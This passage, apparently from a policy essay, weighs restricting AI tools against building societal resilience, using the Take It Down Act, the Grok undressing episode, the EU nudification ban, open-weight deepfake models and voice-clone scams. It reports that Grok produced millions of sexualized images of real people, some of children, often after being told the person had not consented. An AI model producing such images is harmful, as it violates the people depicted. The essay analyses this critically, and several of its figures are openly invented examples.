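where *p* is the chance that the request is valid. Suppose the FTC penalizes one in every 100 valid requests that a platform ignores, so that the expected penalty is about $531. If removing a lawful picture costs the platform $5 in lost business, it should remove anything with more than about a 1% chance of being a real violation. The 1% and the $5 are invented, but the imbalance is real. The Act also protects platforms from being sued for removing something in good faith, even if the image was lawful.

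Someone could exploit the removal rule by sending false requests. A rival could target a performer who posts her own nude pictures, or a politician could demand the removal of an embarrassing but newsworthy photo. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that the rule threatens free expression, privacy and due process, and covers far more material than it should. Greeno (2025), writing in a law journal, finds the wording ambiguous and the exceptions too narrow, and proposes changes that would help the Act survive a constitutional challenge. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, criticizes Congress for passing the Act with minimal debate.

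Such objections succeeded in court in 2020, when France's Constitutional Council struck down the French law. According to Truong and colleagues, the Council objected that the law endangered free expression because platforms had to decide what was illegal without time to wait for a judge. American courts could raise similar concerns. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* notes that many state laws regulating platforms have faced First Amendment challenges, and that the amendment can protect a platform's choices about what to host. No court ruling on the Act's removal rule seems to be public so far.

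There is less direct evidence that deadlines cause wrongful removal. Truong and colleagues cite a report on comments that disappeared from Facebook and YouTube in Germany, France and Sweden during two weeks in 2023. Between 87.5% and 99.7% of them were legal. Germany, which had a 24-hour removal deadline in law at the time, had the highest shares of legal comments. But the shares were high in all three countries, and the figures include comments that users deleted themselves or that broke a platform's stricter rules, so they don't show that the deadline caused the removals.

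Supporters of the Act can reply that intimate images are easier to judge than most speech. A moderator can usually see at once whether a picture is sexual, whereas deciding whether an insult is illegal may require knowing local politics and law. Consent is harder to judge, because a stolen nude can look the same as one that a performer posted herself. A signed statement from the person shown is fairly good evidence about consent, if the platform checks who signed it.

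Wrongly removing a lawful picture is also easier to undo than leaving an intimate image up. A platform can restore the picture a week later, usually with limited harm, but it can't recall an intimate image from everyone who saved it. This is a good reason to remove a reported image before a full investigation, but not to skip the investigation. A performer who loses her account to false reports may lose a month's income, and news photos can lose most of their value within a day.

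A better rule would separate hiding an image from deleting it. The platform would hide a reported image within a few hours, notify the poster, and restore the image if the poster showed that the request was false. Copyright law already lets people contest a removal, but the Take It Down Act has no equivalent procedure. An abuser could use such a procedure to harass the victim or learn her address, but the platform could prevent this by handling the dispute itself and keeping her details private.

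## Restricting generation: Grok and the tools that undress people

A company that runs an image generator can prevent harm by refusing to make images that undress people, while removal deadlines only limit the harm. In January 2026, X and its owner, xAI, belatedly did this with the chatbot Grok, and the number of sexualized images in Grok's public replies seems to have dropped sharply within a week. Governments have found the rest of the market much harder to restrict, where hundreds of websites and freely copied models offer the same service.

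### Nine days on X

X users can address Grok in a public reply, and its answer appears in the same thread. Fontana and colleagues explain that someone who wanted a fake sexual picture of a real woman used to have to find a tool, upload her photo, generate the image in private and post it somewhere else. After xAI gave Grok image editing in December 2025, a single reply under the woman's photo was enough. TechSpot noted that this was also free, unlike the usual undressing apps.

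Demand rose sharply on December 31, when Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from that day to January 8, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

Two teams estimated how many of the images were sexualized. Conger and colleagues, writing for the New York Times, used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of the images and another to judge whether the images were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, classed 12,995 of a random sample of 20,000 images (65%) as sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon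 Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. CCDH applied that rate to all 4.6 million images Grok had made over 11 days and estimated that about 3 million were sexualized. The sample included 101 sexualized images of children, which scales to about 23,000 across all the images.

With a sample that large, chance could shift the 65% by less than one percentage point. The estimate for children is less exact because it rests on 101 cases, which are compatible with a total of about 19,000 to 28,000 images. The definition of "sexualized" matters more than sampling error. CCDH included people in underwear or swimwear, so Musk's picture of himself would probably count. Neither team could check whether the people shown had agreed, but hardly any of them seem to have made the request themselves. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that 95% of posts addressed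 to Grok were replies to someone else's post. In 1,526 later cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, only 57 users presented themselves as the person in the picture.

Even the lower estimate is far larger than earlier collections. At its peak in 2023, Mr. Deepfakes, then one of the largest forums for such material, hosted 43,000 videos.

### What X's limits changed

X restricted Grok in two steps. On January 8 (January 9 in Europe), it limited image generation in public replies to paying subscribers. On January 14, it announced measures to stop Grok from undressing real people (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). Governments had put the company under heavy pressure by then. French authorities opened an investigation on January 2. The British regulator Ofcom opened another on January 12, the day Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and California's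 attorney general opened one on January 14.

Many people saw the paywall as a way to make money from abuse. It was also a weak way to identify offenders, because people can easily give false details and use temporary payment methods, as the deepfake expert Henry Ajder told Fortune (2026). But it excluded most users. Before the change, verified accounts had made only 22% of the images in AI Forensics' data.

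Several groups tested Grok before and after the limits. The table combines results from AI Forensics, Fontana and colleagues, and nine Reuters reporters, whose tests appeared in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

| Period | Where | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 25 to January 1 | Public replies on X | Images showing people in minimal clothing | 53% |
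| January 13 to 14 | Public replies on X | The same | Under 10% |
| January 14 to 16 | Grok chatbot | Reporters' requests that produced sexualized images | 45 of 55 |
| January 27 to 28 | Grok chatbot | The same | 29 of 43 |
| February 19 to March 27 | Public replies on X | Image conversations in which Grok sexualized a real person on request | About 3% |

The first two rows are the best evidence that the limits worked, because the same group counted the same thing in both. If subscribers kept making as many images as before and nobody else signed up, the paywall would have cut the total by 78%. If the share showing people in minimal clothing also fell from 53% to 10%, the number of such images would have dropped by about 96%. This is a rough estimate, because AI Forensics did not publish the total number of images after the change.

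Most of the fall in the share came before X announced its block. AI Forensics takes this as a sign that X had already added some safeguards. The craze may also have been fading, and some users may have worried about prosecution. But Conger and colleagues found that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images, and Reuters confirmed that the flood of public images had stopped.

The 3% in the last row is not directly comparable with the 53%, because Fontana and colleagues counted only cases where a user explicitly asked for a sexualized picture of a real person and got one. They also could not retrieve the images from 1,436 conversations, some of which X may have removed. Their figure shows that the abuse continued, but it can't be used to measure how far the abuse had fallen.

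The limits did much less outside public replies. X's announcement did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could make more explicit images in private. The Reuters reporters submitted clothed photos of themselves and one another, and often told Grok that the person had not consented or was vulnerable. Grok usually produced the image anyway. The drop from 82% to 67% between the two rounds could be due to chance, given the small number of requests.

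Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same or nearly the same requests. CIR, a research group that investigates online abuse, argues in *Grok’d* that even basic filters are effective, on the evidence that rival tools were "far less visibly abused". That comparison is a little unfair because most chatbots, unlike Grok, don't post their pictures in public. The Reuters test is more convincing because it gave each chatbot similar prompts. The difference also lasted. In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that three rivals had blocked prompts that WIRED tested, while Google's Gemini gave mixed results.

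### The European ban

After the outrage over Grok, the European Union banned AI nudification apps. Lawmakers added the ban to a package of amendments to the AI Act in May 2026, and it began to apply on December 2, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

The ban covers systems made to produce non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. It also covers systems that companies put on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The second rule matters for chatbots like Grok, which have many other uses. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) lists safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards.

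But the ban may not cover many of the pictures that prompted it. According to Faisal (2026), in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, it applies to realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and a picture of a woman in a bikini may show neither. Indicator, a publication about online deception, raised the same doubt about the American 48-hour removal rule. British law on sharing intimate images is broader and includes pictures of people in underwear or transparent clothing, according to CIR. AI Forensics would go further, because a fake that removes a Muslim woman's hijab can violate her without showing anything sexual.

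A day after the ban took effect, people in the EU could still open nine of the ten most popular undressing websites, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge enforcement, but the final text had been public since July, and most of the large sites had not left in advance despite the threat of a fine.

Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Indicator estimates the whole market for undressing apps at a little over $36 million, so one maximum fine could bankrupt any ordinary operator. But regulators first have to find the operator, who may be anonymous and outside Europe. The ban is therefore likely to affect large companies more, because they have offices, customers and other products to protect.

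### Punishing people who make the images

Many laws punish people for sharing a sexual deepfake but not for making one. The Take It Down Act's criminal provisions cover publication. According to AI Forensics, an EU directive does not require member states to punish makers unless they also make the image accessible to many people. But in Britain, people can be prosecuted for creating such images, a lawyer told Reuters.

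The main argument for punishing creation is that a sexual picture needs the consent of the person shown, as Benn holds, so the maker has wronged someone before anyone else sees it. A practical argument is that once the file exists, the maker can use it for blackmail, post it in anger or lose the phone it is on. A law that covers only sharing applies when the damage is hardest to undo. AI Forensics adds that some chatbots' share features can leave a conversation open to search engines even if the user never posts it on a platform.

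Enforcement is the main difficulty. Police rarely hear about an image that nobody has shared, and looking for one means searching private devices. Some makers are schoolchildren, and a criminal record could be too harsh a punishment for them. Keren-Paz's comparison with private fantasy is also somewhat persuasive when the maker soon deletes the picture and nobody else learns about it.

In the Grok episode, the evidence was public. CIR collected 1,625 abusive requests from one hour on January 7 and found at least a rough location for 16 of the 20 most active accounts. Those 16 were spread over at least ten countries, with only one in Britain and one in Spain. No national police force could have dealt with more than a few of them, while a restriction by X applied to all of them at once.

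### The companies that undressing websites depend on

*The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, a 2025 paper, reports that more than 200 undressing services run on openly available models. Many of these services share suppliers. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites Indicator's audit of 85 such websites. Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and Google provided a simple sign-in for 53. If one of these suppliers enforced a strict policy, it could disrupt dozens of websites, including some that ignore regulators.

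Payment companies have similar power, but research reviewed in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* suggests that cutting off money has a limited effect. Sites and creators turn to cryptocurrency, smaller advertising networks or payments made elsewhere. Higher prices might not deter many buyers. Some services charge as little as $0.06 per image, so even a tenfold increase would raise the price to only $0.60. Losing the option to pay by card may deter more people than a higher price would, because buying cryptocurrency takes effort.

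App stores and advertising networks can make these tools harder to find. That might deter people who act on impulse, but there is little public evidence of how much it reduces traffic.

Victims can also put pressure on a supplier by suing it. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in January over explicit deepfakes of her. A lawsuit is more promising against a large company than against an anonymous website, because the victim knows whom to sue and the company can afford to pay.

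### After the largest deepfake site closed

Mr. Deepfakes shut down in May 2025 after a service provider cut it off. A week earlier, the U.S. House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Ribeiro) tests whether activity then fell or moved to three other forums.

The forums were already growing, so comparing activity before and after the two events would not have isolated their effect. For each section devoted to sexual deepfakes, they built a comparison, called a synthetic control, by combining other pornographic sections of the same forum in the proportions that best matched the deepfake section's earlier activity. If the deepfake section then grew faster than this combination, the difference is the estimated effect of the two events.

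All three forums became busier than predicted. Each week, the deepfake section on one received about 737 more posts than predicted, the section for AI-generated images on another received about 103 more, and 4chan's board for sexual requests received about 3,294 more. Of 1,000 sampled posts that opened threads on the 4chan board, 86% asked for sexual deepfakes. The evidence for the 4chan increase is statistically weaker because the researchers had only nine other boards to compare that board with.

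The increase is often larger than users moving from Mr. Deepfakes could plausibly explain. That site collected 48,734 posts over about seven years, an average of roughly 130 a week. Even if it was several times busier near the end, its users could hardly account for the whole rise on 4chan. Better and cheaper AI tools may explain much of the rest, because they would increase activity in deepfake sections but not in the ordinary pornography sections used for comparison. On one forum, the growth began in March, before either event.

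The study therefore can't show how many Mr. Deepfakes users moved elsewhere and how many gave up. But there is precedent for users moving to other sites. Mr. Deepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum in 2018. The same year, two large sex advertising sites closed around the time of a new American law, and within months advertising grew on sites outside American jurisdiction.

### Why banned models stay available

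On 4chan's request board, users post a photo of someone and ask others to make a sexual image from it. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) identified 24,105 sexual deepfakes posted there over 41 days in early 2026. More than half showed people who were not celebrities. A commercial detector attributed two thirds of the videos to a single open-weight model, and 58% of the fully synthetic images to two groups of open-weight models.

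Users run their own copies of these models and also adapt them to make sexual images, then share the adapted versions. Nearly all the adapted models that Cui and colleagues found were in one archive. Hosting sites had deleted 63% of the archived models at least once, but people could still download them. The researchers conclude that hosts should focus on stopping harmful models before they are published.

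Limiting access to powerful computers would not help much either. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, simulated the computing needs of several kinds of AI misuse, including deepfakes. Ten older chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for any of them. Ordinary work such as transcribing customer calls or predicting protein structures needs more computing than these attacks, so a limit strict enough to stop the attacks would also stop much useful work.

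A ban on selling undressing tools therefore cannot stop a determined person with some technical skill from making images, whether for themselves or for others. A creation offence that leaves out people who *request* an image would miss most of the users who drive demand on such a board.

### Why making it harder still helps

Most people who want these images do not run a model themselves. Requesters on the 4chan board generally lack the skill to do so and rely on a small group of providers, the most active of whom posted 780 items. They have to ask a stranger and wait for a response that may not come. If a mainstream chatbot refuses, some people will go to that trouble, but many probably won't.

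The Grok episode supports this view. Undressing services had existed for years, but use rose sharply when a free tool became part of a platform people already used. Grok posted an average of at least 200,000 sexualized images of women a day, about 340 times the daily number Cui and colleagues found on the 4chan board. The comparison is rough, because the board's images were more explicit and people use open-weight models in many other places. But X's users would very likely have made far fewer images if they had first had to install software or pay an unfamiliar website.

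How much a restriction helps depends on what blocked users do next:

share of harm prevented = *b* × (1 − *d* × *k*)

Here *b* is the share of images that the restriction blocks, *d* is the share of those that people then make with another tool, and *k* is how harmful a displaced image is relative to the original. Suppose a chatbot blocks 90% of abusive images, and people make a fifth of the blocked ones elsewhere. If the displaced images are equally harmful, the restriction prevents 72% of the harm. If they are three times as harmful, it prevents 36%. The restriction increases total harm only if they are more than five times as harmful.

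Displaced images could be more harmful, because a dedicated undressing tool may produce full nudity where Grok produced a bikini. They could also be less harmful, because Grok's replies appeared under the victim's own post, where her friends and followers could see them. Nobody has measured *d* or *k* for the people X blocked. Their most obvious alternative was Grok's website, which X could have closed off at the same time.

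People who continue after a restriction are likely to be the most committed. Fontana and colleagues linked 839 users to confirmed cases after X's limits. Of these, 170 repeat users accounted for 56% of the cases, and nine users accounted for 20%. Suspending those nine accounts could have prevented up to a fifth of the cases without affecting anyone else's use of Grok, although some of the nine would probably have opened new accounts or switched to another tool.

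## When reducing vulnerability does better than restriction

X controlled Grok, so it could sharply reduce the tool's public undressing of people in images within days. No company controls voice cloning in the same way. Banks have had more promising results against scams, because they can hold a payment whatever software the scammer used. Reducing vulnerability tends to do better than restriction when an attack needs someone to act before it does harm, and when a company can provide the defence automatically. Restriction tends to work better if the harm is complete as soon as the material exists, or if a single success would be a catastrophe.

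### What restriction costs honest users

Nearly every limit on an AI system also blocks some honest uses. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" and propose judging it by two ratios. In simplified form, they are:

value ratio = harm from all misuses ÷ value of all honest uses

targetedness ratio = share of the harm prevented ÷ share of the honest value lost

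Multiplying them gives the harm prevented for each dollar of value lost to honest users. If the product is above 1, the limit does more good than harm, not counting the cost of running it.

In an invented example, honest customers get $500,000 of value a month from a voice-cloning website, and scammers use it to do $100,000 of harm. The value ratio is 0.2. Closing the site would prevent all the harm but destroy all the value, so the targetedness ratio is 1 and the product of the two ratios is only 0.2. A consent check that prevents 60% of the harm and loses 2% of the value to honest customers has a targetedness ratio of 30 and a product of 6. It prevents $60,000 of harm at a cost of $10,000. But if four fifths of that harm is displaced to other tools, the check prevents only $12,000 of harm, the product falls to 1.2, and the check is barely worthwhile.

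Anderljung and Hazell consider limits on capabilities justified when later defences are inadequate, the harm is large and the limit is well targeted. They would prefer that some tools did not exist, such as DeepNude, an app that removed people's clothes in photos. They are much less hopeful about stopping language models from writing phishing emails, because these can look just like marketing. Systems that scan incoming mail may protect people better.

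In 2023, they also expected filters on image generators to block far more innocent requests than harmful ones, for example by rejecting any prompt with the phrase "breast stroke". Three years later, Reuters reporters asked several chatbots to undress people in photos, and Grok's main rivals refused nearly every time. This kind of request therefore seems easier to recognize than the paper suggests, though the reporters did not measure how many innocent requests the same chatbots refuse.

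### Restriction as a way to buy time

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner distinguishes limits on the most advanced models of the day from limits on a fixed ability, such as hacking a power grid. Training the most advanced models costs more every year, so only a few companies can do it and governments can watch them. But matching an existing ability quickly gets cheaper, so containing that ability indefinitely would mean watching ever more people and computers.

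Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between an ability's first appearance in a leading model and its spread to everyone. She argues that governments and companies should use this time to prepare, and that they can lengthen it by delaying the open release of new abilities and forecasting dangerous ones earlier. She therefore accepts some restriction, as long as people use the extra time.

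The buffer may be too short for much preparation. In 2024, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). By mid-2026, estimates had fallen to between 3 and 12 months. The Take It Down Act gave platforms a year to set up a removal process, and the European Union took about 11 months after the outrage over Grok to bring a ban into force. A buffer of that length leaves time to bring one law into force at best, but not to find out whether it works.

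A model can also become more dangerous after its release. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe improvements that don't require a new base model, such as giving a model more computing time for each answer or connecting it to other software. In one example, a small open-weight model matched larger reasoning models with the help of a technique that uses more computing per answer. Developers can't foresee every such improvement when they test a model before release. Goemans and colleagues conclude that controls on models are still useful but need to be combined with other measures, including resilience.

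Anyone can already download tools for voice cloning and making fake nudes, so the buffer has ended for those uses. Toner's argument is still useful for abilities that only the leading companies have.

### The argument for resilience first

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, because whether an output is harmful depends on facts the model lacks. An attacker can ask one model to summarize someone's public posts and another to write a friendly email. Each request is harmless by itself, and only the attacker's own program combines the results into a phishing attack.

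This argument is convincing for phishing, and Anderljung and Hazell, who are more favourable to restriction, reach nearly the same conclusion about it. It is weaker for requests to remove a woman's clothes in a photo, because the request itself contains most of the information needed to decide whether to refuse. It doesn't show whether she consented, but so few of these requests are honest that refusing them blocks little legitimate use.

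Narayanan and Kapoor also think restriction is brittle. If a society relies on a few companies to keep dangerous AI to themselves, one leak or cheaper training method can defeat the strategy, and the damage is greater if nobody has built other defences. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that restricting access may help defenders in the short run, but expect it to gain them a few months at most. They also warn that restriction can block protective technology. The American government once tried to limit the spread of encryption software because criminals could use it. It later dropped most of those limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

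Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. Programs that find security flaws automatically have been freely available for years, and defenders benefited because they had better access to the systems they were testing. But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI, and that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. Someone who expects several new dangers within a few years has less reason to trust that defences will keep up. Toner admits that her own strategy might fail if dangers arrive that quickly.

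Support for resilience has nonetheless become mainstream. In 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from the leading AI companies, agreed on a list of priorities for AI safety research. They made societal resilience a fourth pillar, alongside risk assessment, safe development and control, because the growing number of incidents showed that prevention alone was not enough. The list still includes preventive measures. For sexual images, these include filtering abusive material out of training data and removing models' ability to undress people.

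### When a single success is a catastrophe

The case for putting restriction first is strongest for attacks that could kill thousands or millions of people. Toner summarizes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. She agrees with them about the danger, but doesn't agree that governments can indefinitely prevent such abilities from spreading.

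If *n* people try such an attack independently and each has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A moderately good defence reduces the risk of catastrophe much more when few people can attempt to cause one. If 1,000 attackers each have a 1% chance of success, a catastrophe is almost certain. Halving each attacker's chance still leaves the risk above 99%, although halving each phone scammer's chance would halve the losses from scams. If restriction first cuts the number of attackers to 10, the risk falls to about 10%, and halving each attacker's chance then lowers it to about 5%.

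A defence that cut each attacker's chance of success by 99% would prevent about as much harm as a restriction that cut attempts by 99%, so the formula alone gives no reason to prefer restriction. But banks learned to stop scams by studying thousands that succeeded, and nobody can improve a defence against pandemics that way. A refund or an apology also can't repair the harm a pandemic does. When the possible harm is that large, it makes sense to give up more legitimate uses of AI to prevent it.

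Restricting AI would not be enough to prevent harm. Anderljung and Hazell describe two researchers who changed a drug-discovery program so that it looked for poisonous molecules instead of avoiding them. Within hours, the program had listed more than 40,000 while running on a 2015 MacBook, so limits on powerful computers would not have prevented this. But the molecules can't harm anyone until someone makes them, so they also recommend that companies that synthesize chemicals screen their orders.

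Anderljung and Hazell count the screening of DNA orders as a limit on capabilities, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it as a way to build resilience. Supporters of restriction and supporters of resilience therefore want some of the same measures and disagree partly about what to call them. Screening reduces vulnerability because it makes an attack less likely to succeed without changing the AI system, even though it restricts access to DNA.

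### A worked comparison

Scams are easier to compare because their losses can be added together. In a hypothetical example, scammers make 10,000 attempts, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $5,000, for a total loss of $1 million.

A restriction on voice-cloning companies blocks 60% of scam attempts, but scammers make half of those again with other tools, so attempts fall by 30%. Code words stop 16% of the scams that would have succeeded, because 40% of families have one, half of the targets in those families ask for it, and asking works 80% of the time. Banks that hold suspicious payments stop 40%.

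| Measures | Attempts | Chance of success | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 2% | $1,000,000 |
| Code words | 10,000 | 1.68% | $840,000 |
| Restriction | 7,000 | 2% | $700,000 |
| Bank hold | 10,000 | 1.2% | $600,000 |
| Restriction and code words | 7,000 | 1.68% | $588,000 |
| All three | 7,000 | about 1% | $352,800 |

The bank hold alone does almost as well as restriction and code words together. But the order depends on assumptions that nobody has measured well:

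- **Displacement.** If more than about 73% of the blocked attempts return through other tools, restriction saves less than code words.
- **Who gives up.** Restriction may mainly deter amateurs. If the 3,000 attempts it prevents would have succeeded only 1% of the time, it prevents 30 of the 200 successful scams and leaves a loss of $850,000, slightly worse than code words.
- **How many families prepare.** If 80% of families had a code word, the loss would be $680,000, slightly better than with restriction.
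- **How scammers collect the money.** If a third of the scams that would have succeeded use cash couriers or another route that the banks can't see, the hold leaves a loss of $733,000, worse than restriction.

The bank hold's advantage is clearest if restriction fails. Suppose a free voice cloner makes the restriction useless and doubles the number of attempts. The loss rises to $2 million with no defence and to $1.2 million with the hold, because the bank still stops the same share of scams.

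The total for all three measures is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that each measure stops the same share of scams whatever the others do. The people who remember to ask for a code word may be the same people who would have listened to their bank, in which case the bank would stop fewer additional scams.

### What tips the balance

The cases differ in ways that explain much of why one approach beats the other.

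A scammer needs the victim to pay, which gives her family, her bank or a bystander a chance to stop him. Someone who makes a fake nude of a classmate needs nothing from her, so she can't protect herself by being careful. Political deepfakes fall in between, because they work only if viewers believe them but require nothing from the politician. A sextortion victim can avoid losing money by refusing to pay, but the fear starts with the first threat.

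If Benn is right that a sexual picture needs the consent of the person it shows, a deepfake made without it wrongs her as soon as it exists, and no later measure can prevent that part of the harm. Most of the remaining harm depends on who sees the image and how they react, so removing it quickly and blaming her less can still help. In the harm formula, restriction can lower the number of attempts and later measures can lower the loss, but defences can do little to stop an attempt from succeeding.

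It also matters whether anyone can undo the harm. A bank can refund stolen money, but a platform can't delete the copies of an image that people have already saved.

Restriction is easier when few companies supply the tool. X's limits seem to have cut sexualized images in Grok's public replies by roughly 96%, but closing the largest deepfake site produced no visible fall in activity on the forums researchers studied. Defense is also easier when it can rely on a few institutions. Scammers usually have to move the money through a bank, whatever software they use, and there are far fewer banks to work with than families.

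Finally, automatic defences protect people who have never heard of the danger. Phishing training at an American hospital system lowered clicks by only 1.7 percentage points. Under Britain's repayment rules, which didn't require customers to learn anything, the value of scam payments fell by about 21%. The figures measure different things, and the rules may not have caused the whole fall, but the gap is what one would expect if automatic defences work better than training.

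| Harm | Does the victim have to act? | Can anyone undo it? | Who supplies the tool? | Honest uses lost | Better first measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned-voice scam | Yes | Partly, with a refund | Many companies, free models | Some | Bank checks |
| Political deepfake | No, but viewers must believe it | Partly, with a correction | Many companies, free models | Many | Source checking, labels |
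| Sexual deepfake from a major chatbot | No | No | A few companies | Few | Restriction |
| Sexual deepfake from an open-weight model | No | No | Anyone with a copy | Few, or many if the law bans whole models | Restriction before release, then removal |
| Biological attack with AI help | No | No | A few companies at first | Some | Restriction to buy time, then screening of orders |

These conditions were partly drawn from the cases they fit, so older technologies provide a somewhat fairer test. Email has many honest uses, anyone can send it, and spam does little harm until someone reads and believes it. All of this favours defence, and email companies do filter spam automatically. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies didn't invest in stopping it. Nuclear weapons favour restriction, because few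 suppliers can enrich uranium, nobody can undo an explosion, and defence is very difficult. Governments therefore try to limit who can build them.

Sexual deepfakes from open-weight models are the hardest case, because the harm warrants restriction but the tools have already spread. Developers can still add safeguards to new models before releasing them. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) consider filtering harmful material out of the training data one of the most durable safeguards, since users can't simply turn on an ability the model never learned. But people on deepfake forums already retrain models on sexual images, and the older models remain available.

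### Who does the work

"Resilience" can be a euphemism for leaving people to protect themselves. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges the objection that such language makes harmful technology seem inevitable and shifts responsibility to the people who have to "adjust". It adds that technology companies have used the word in promotional material and in arguments against regulation.

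The objection is right that several measures put work on people who didn't cause the problem. An 84-year-old has to remember a code word, and a woman shown in a deepfake has to hunt for copies of it. This work also adds up. If 10 million families each spend ten minutes choosing and practicing a code word, they spend almost 1.7 million hours in total. If a voice-cloning company makes each of 100,000 customers spend a minute proving consent, they spend about 1,700 hours. The code word also works against other companies' tools, but a thousandfold difference in effort is a good reason to ask the company to act first.

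The objection doesn't apply to every kind of resilience. When a bank holds a payment or a platform blocks copies of an image, a company provides most of the protection. To measure such contributions, Simons and colleagues consider how far a company's products expose other people to risk, whether the company helps them notice and recover from failures, and whether it makes the next failure less likely. They tried this method on Microsoft's public documents about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for users. Documents alone can't show how well a promised safeguard works, but a public comparison could at least embarrass companies that promise none.

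Kapoor and Narayanan also consider restriction unfair, because it burdens companies that build useful tools rather than the criminals who misuse them. This complaint is reasonable when applied to limits on general-purpose models, but less persuasive when a company earns money from a feature, knows how people abuse it and could prevent most of the abuse cheaply.

### Countries with weaker defences

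An open-weight model becomes available in every country at once, including countries that lack defences against its misuse. Holds on unusual payments require banks that can spot them, and deadlines for removing content require moderators who read the local language. Some writers on AI governance therefore argue that better defences in rich countries can't justify releasing a dangerous model to everyone.

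The cases support the worry. The media literacy course in Bihar worked, but it used specially selected instructors, and a poor state may struggle to provide them everywhere. One woman interviewed in Bangladesh expected the police to blame her for a deepfake, so a new law would do little for women like her unless the police also changed.

Being poor gives people some protection from scams because they have less money to steal. In another invented example, a call to a rich country succeeds 1% of the time and brings in $12,500 when it does, for an average of $125 per call. A call to a poorer country with weaker defences succeeds 5% of the time but brings in only $500, for an average of $25. If each call costs $30 in wages, scammers will call only the rich country. If AI cuts the cost to $1, calling either country is profitable. Cheap automated calls in local languages could therefore increase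 scams most in places where people have had little reason to prepare.

Restriction can hurt the same countries. Tse and colleagues point out that open-weight models are easier to adapt to languages that large companies neglect, and that people can run them without a reliable internet connection. A ban on open release would take these benefits away from people who have few alternatives. Sharing defences would harm them less. A country doesn't have to be rich to pass a strict law. India has already set a two-hour deadline for removing intimate images, although enforcing such a law takes more resources than passing it.

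Governments would also need to know where defences are weak. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes indicators of how exposed a society is to a given AI risk, how well it could cope with a shock and how well it could adapt over time. According to Simons and colleagues, its first trial assessed Australia. A trial in a country with fewer resources would better test whether the indicators reveal the gaps that matter most.

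### Who pays

Everyone benefits a little when a society becomes harder to harm, so nobody has much reason to pay for it. Simons and colleagues report that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this as a reason individual organizations invest too little.

When a company can prevent harm that falls mostly on others, liability can give it a reason to do so. Suppose a bank could prevent £3 million of losses to the public by spending £1 million on finding criminals' accounts. If only £300,000 of those losses would fall on the bank, it will not spend the money. If it has to repay half of them, it saves £1.5 million by spending £1 million. Britain's repayment rules work this way, and Anderljung and Hazell give an older American example. A 1974 law lets people challenge unauthorized credit card charges above $50, which gives card companies a reason to invest in security.

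Liability gives companies no reason to fund school courses or helplines, because no company loses money when they are missing. Taxes have to cover most of the cost. A levy on AI companies and online platforms would be fairer, since they profit from the technology, but it would miss foreign developers who give their models away. Tse and colleagues also note that nobody has settled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model to do harm.

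Politics makes underfunding worse. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that resilience needs new laws, budgets and cooperation between many agencies, which the American government finds difficult. The president can restrict a few companies with a single order, and doing so has moral appeal because it puts the burden on those who created the risk. A government may choose restriction because it is easier to announce, even where resilience would prevent more harm.

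### Whether promised resilience can excuse a risky release

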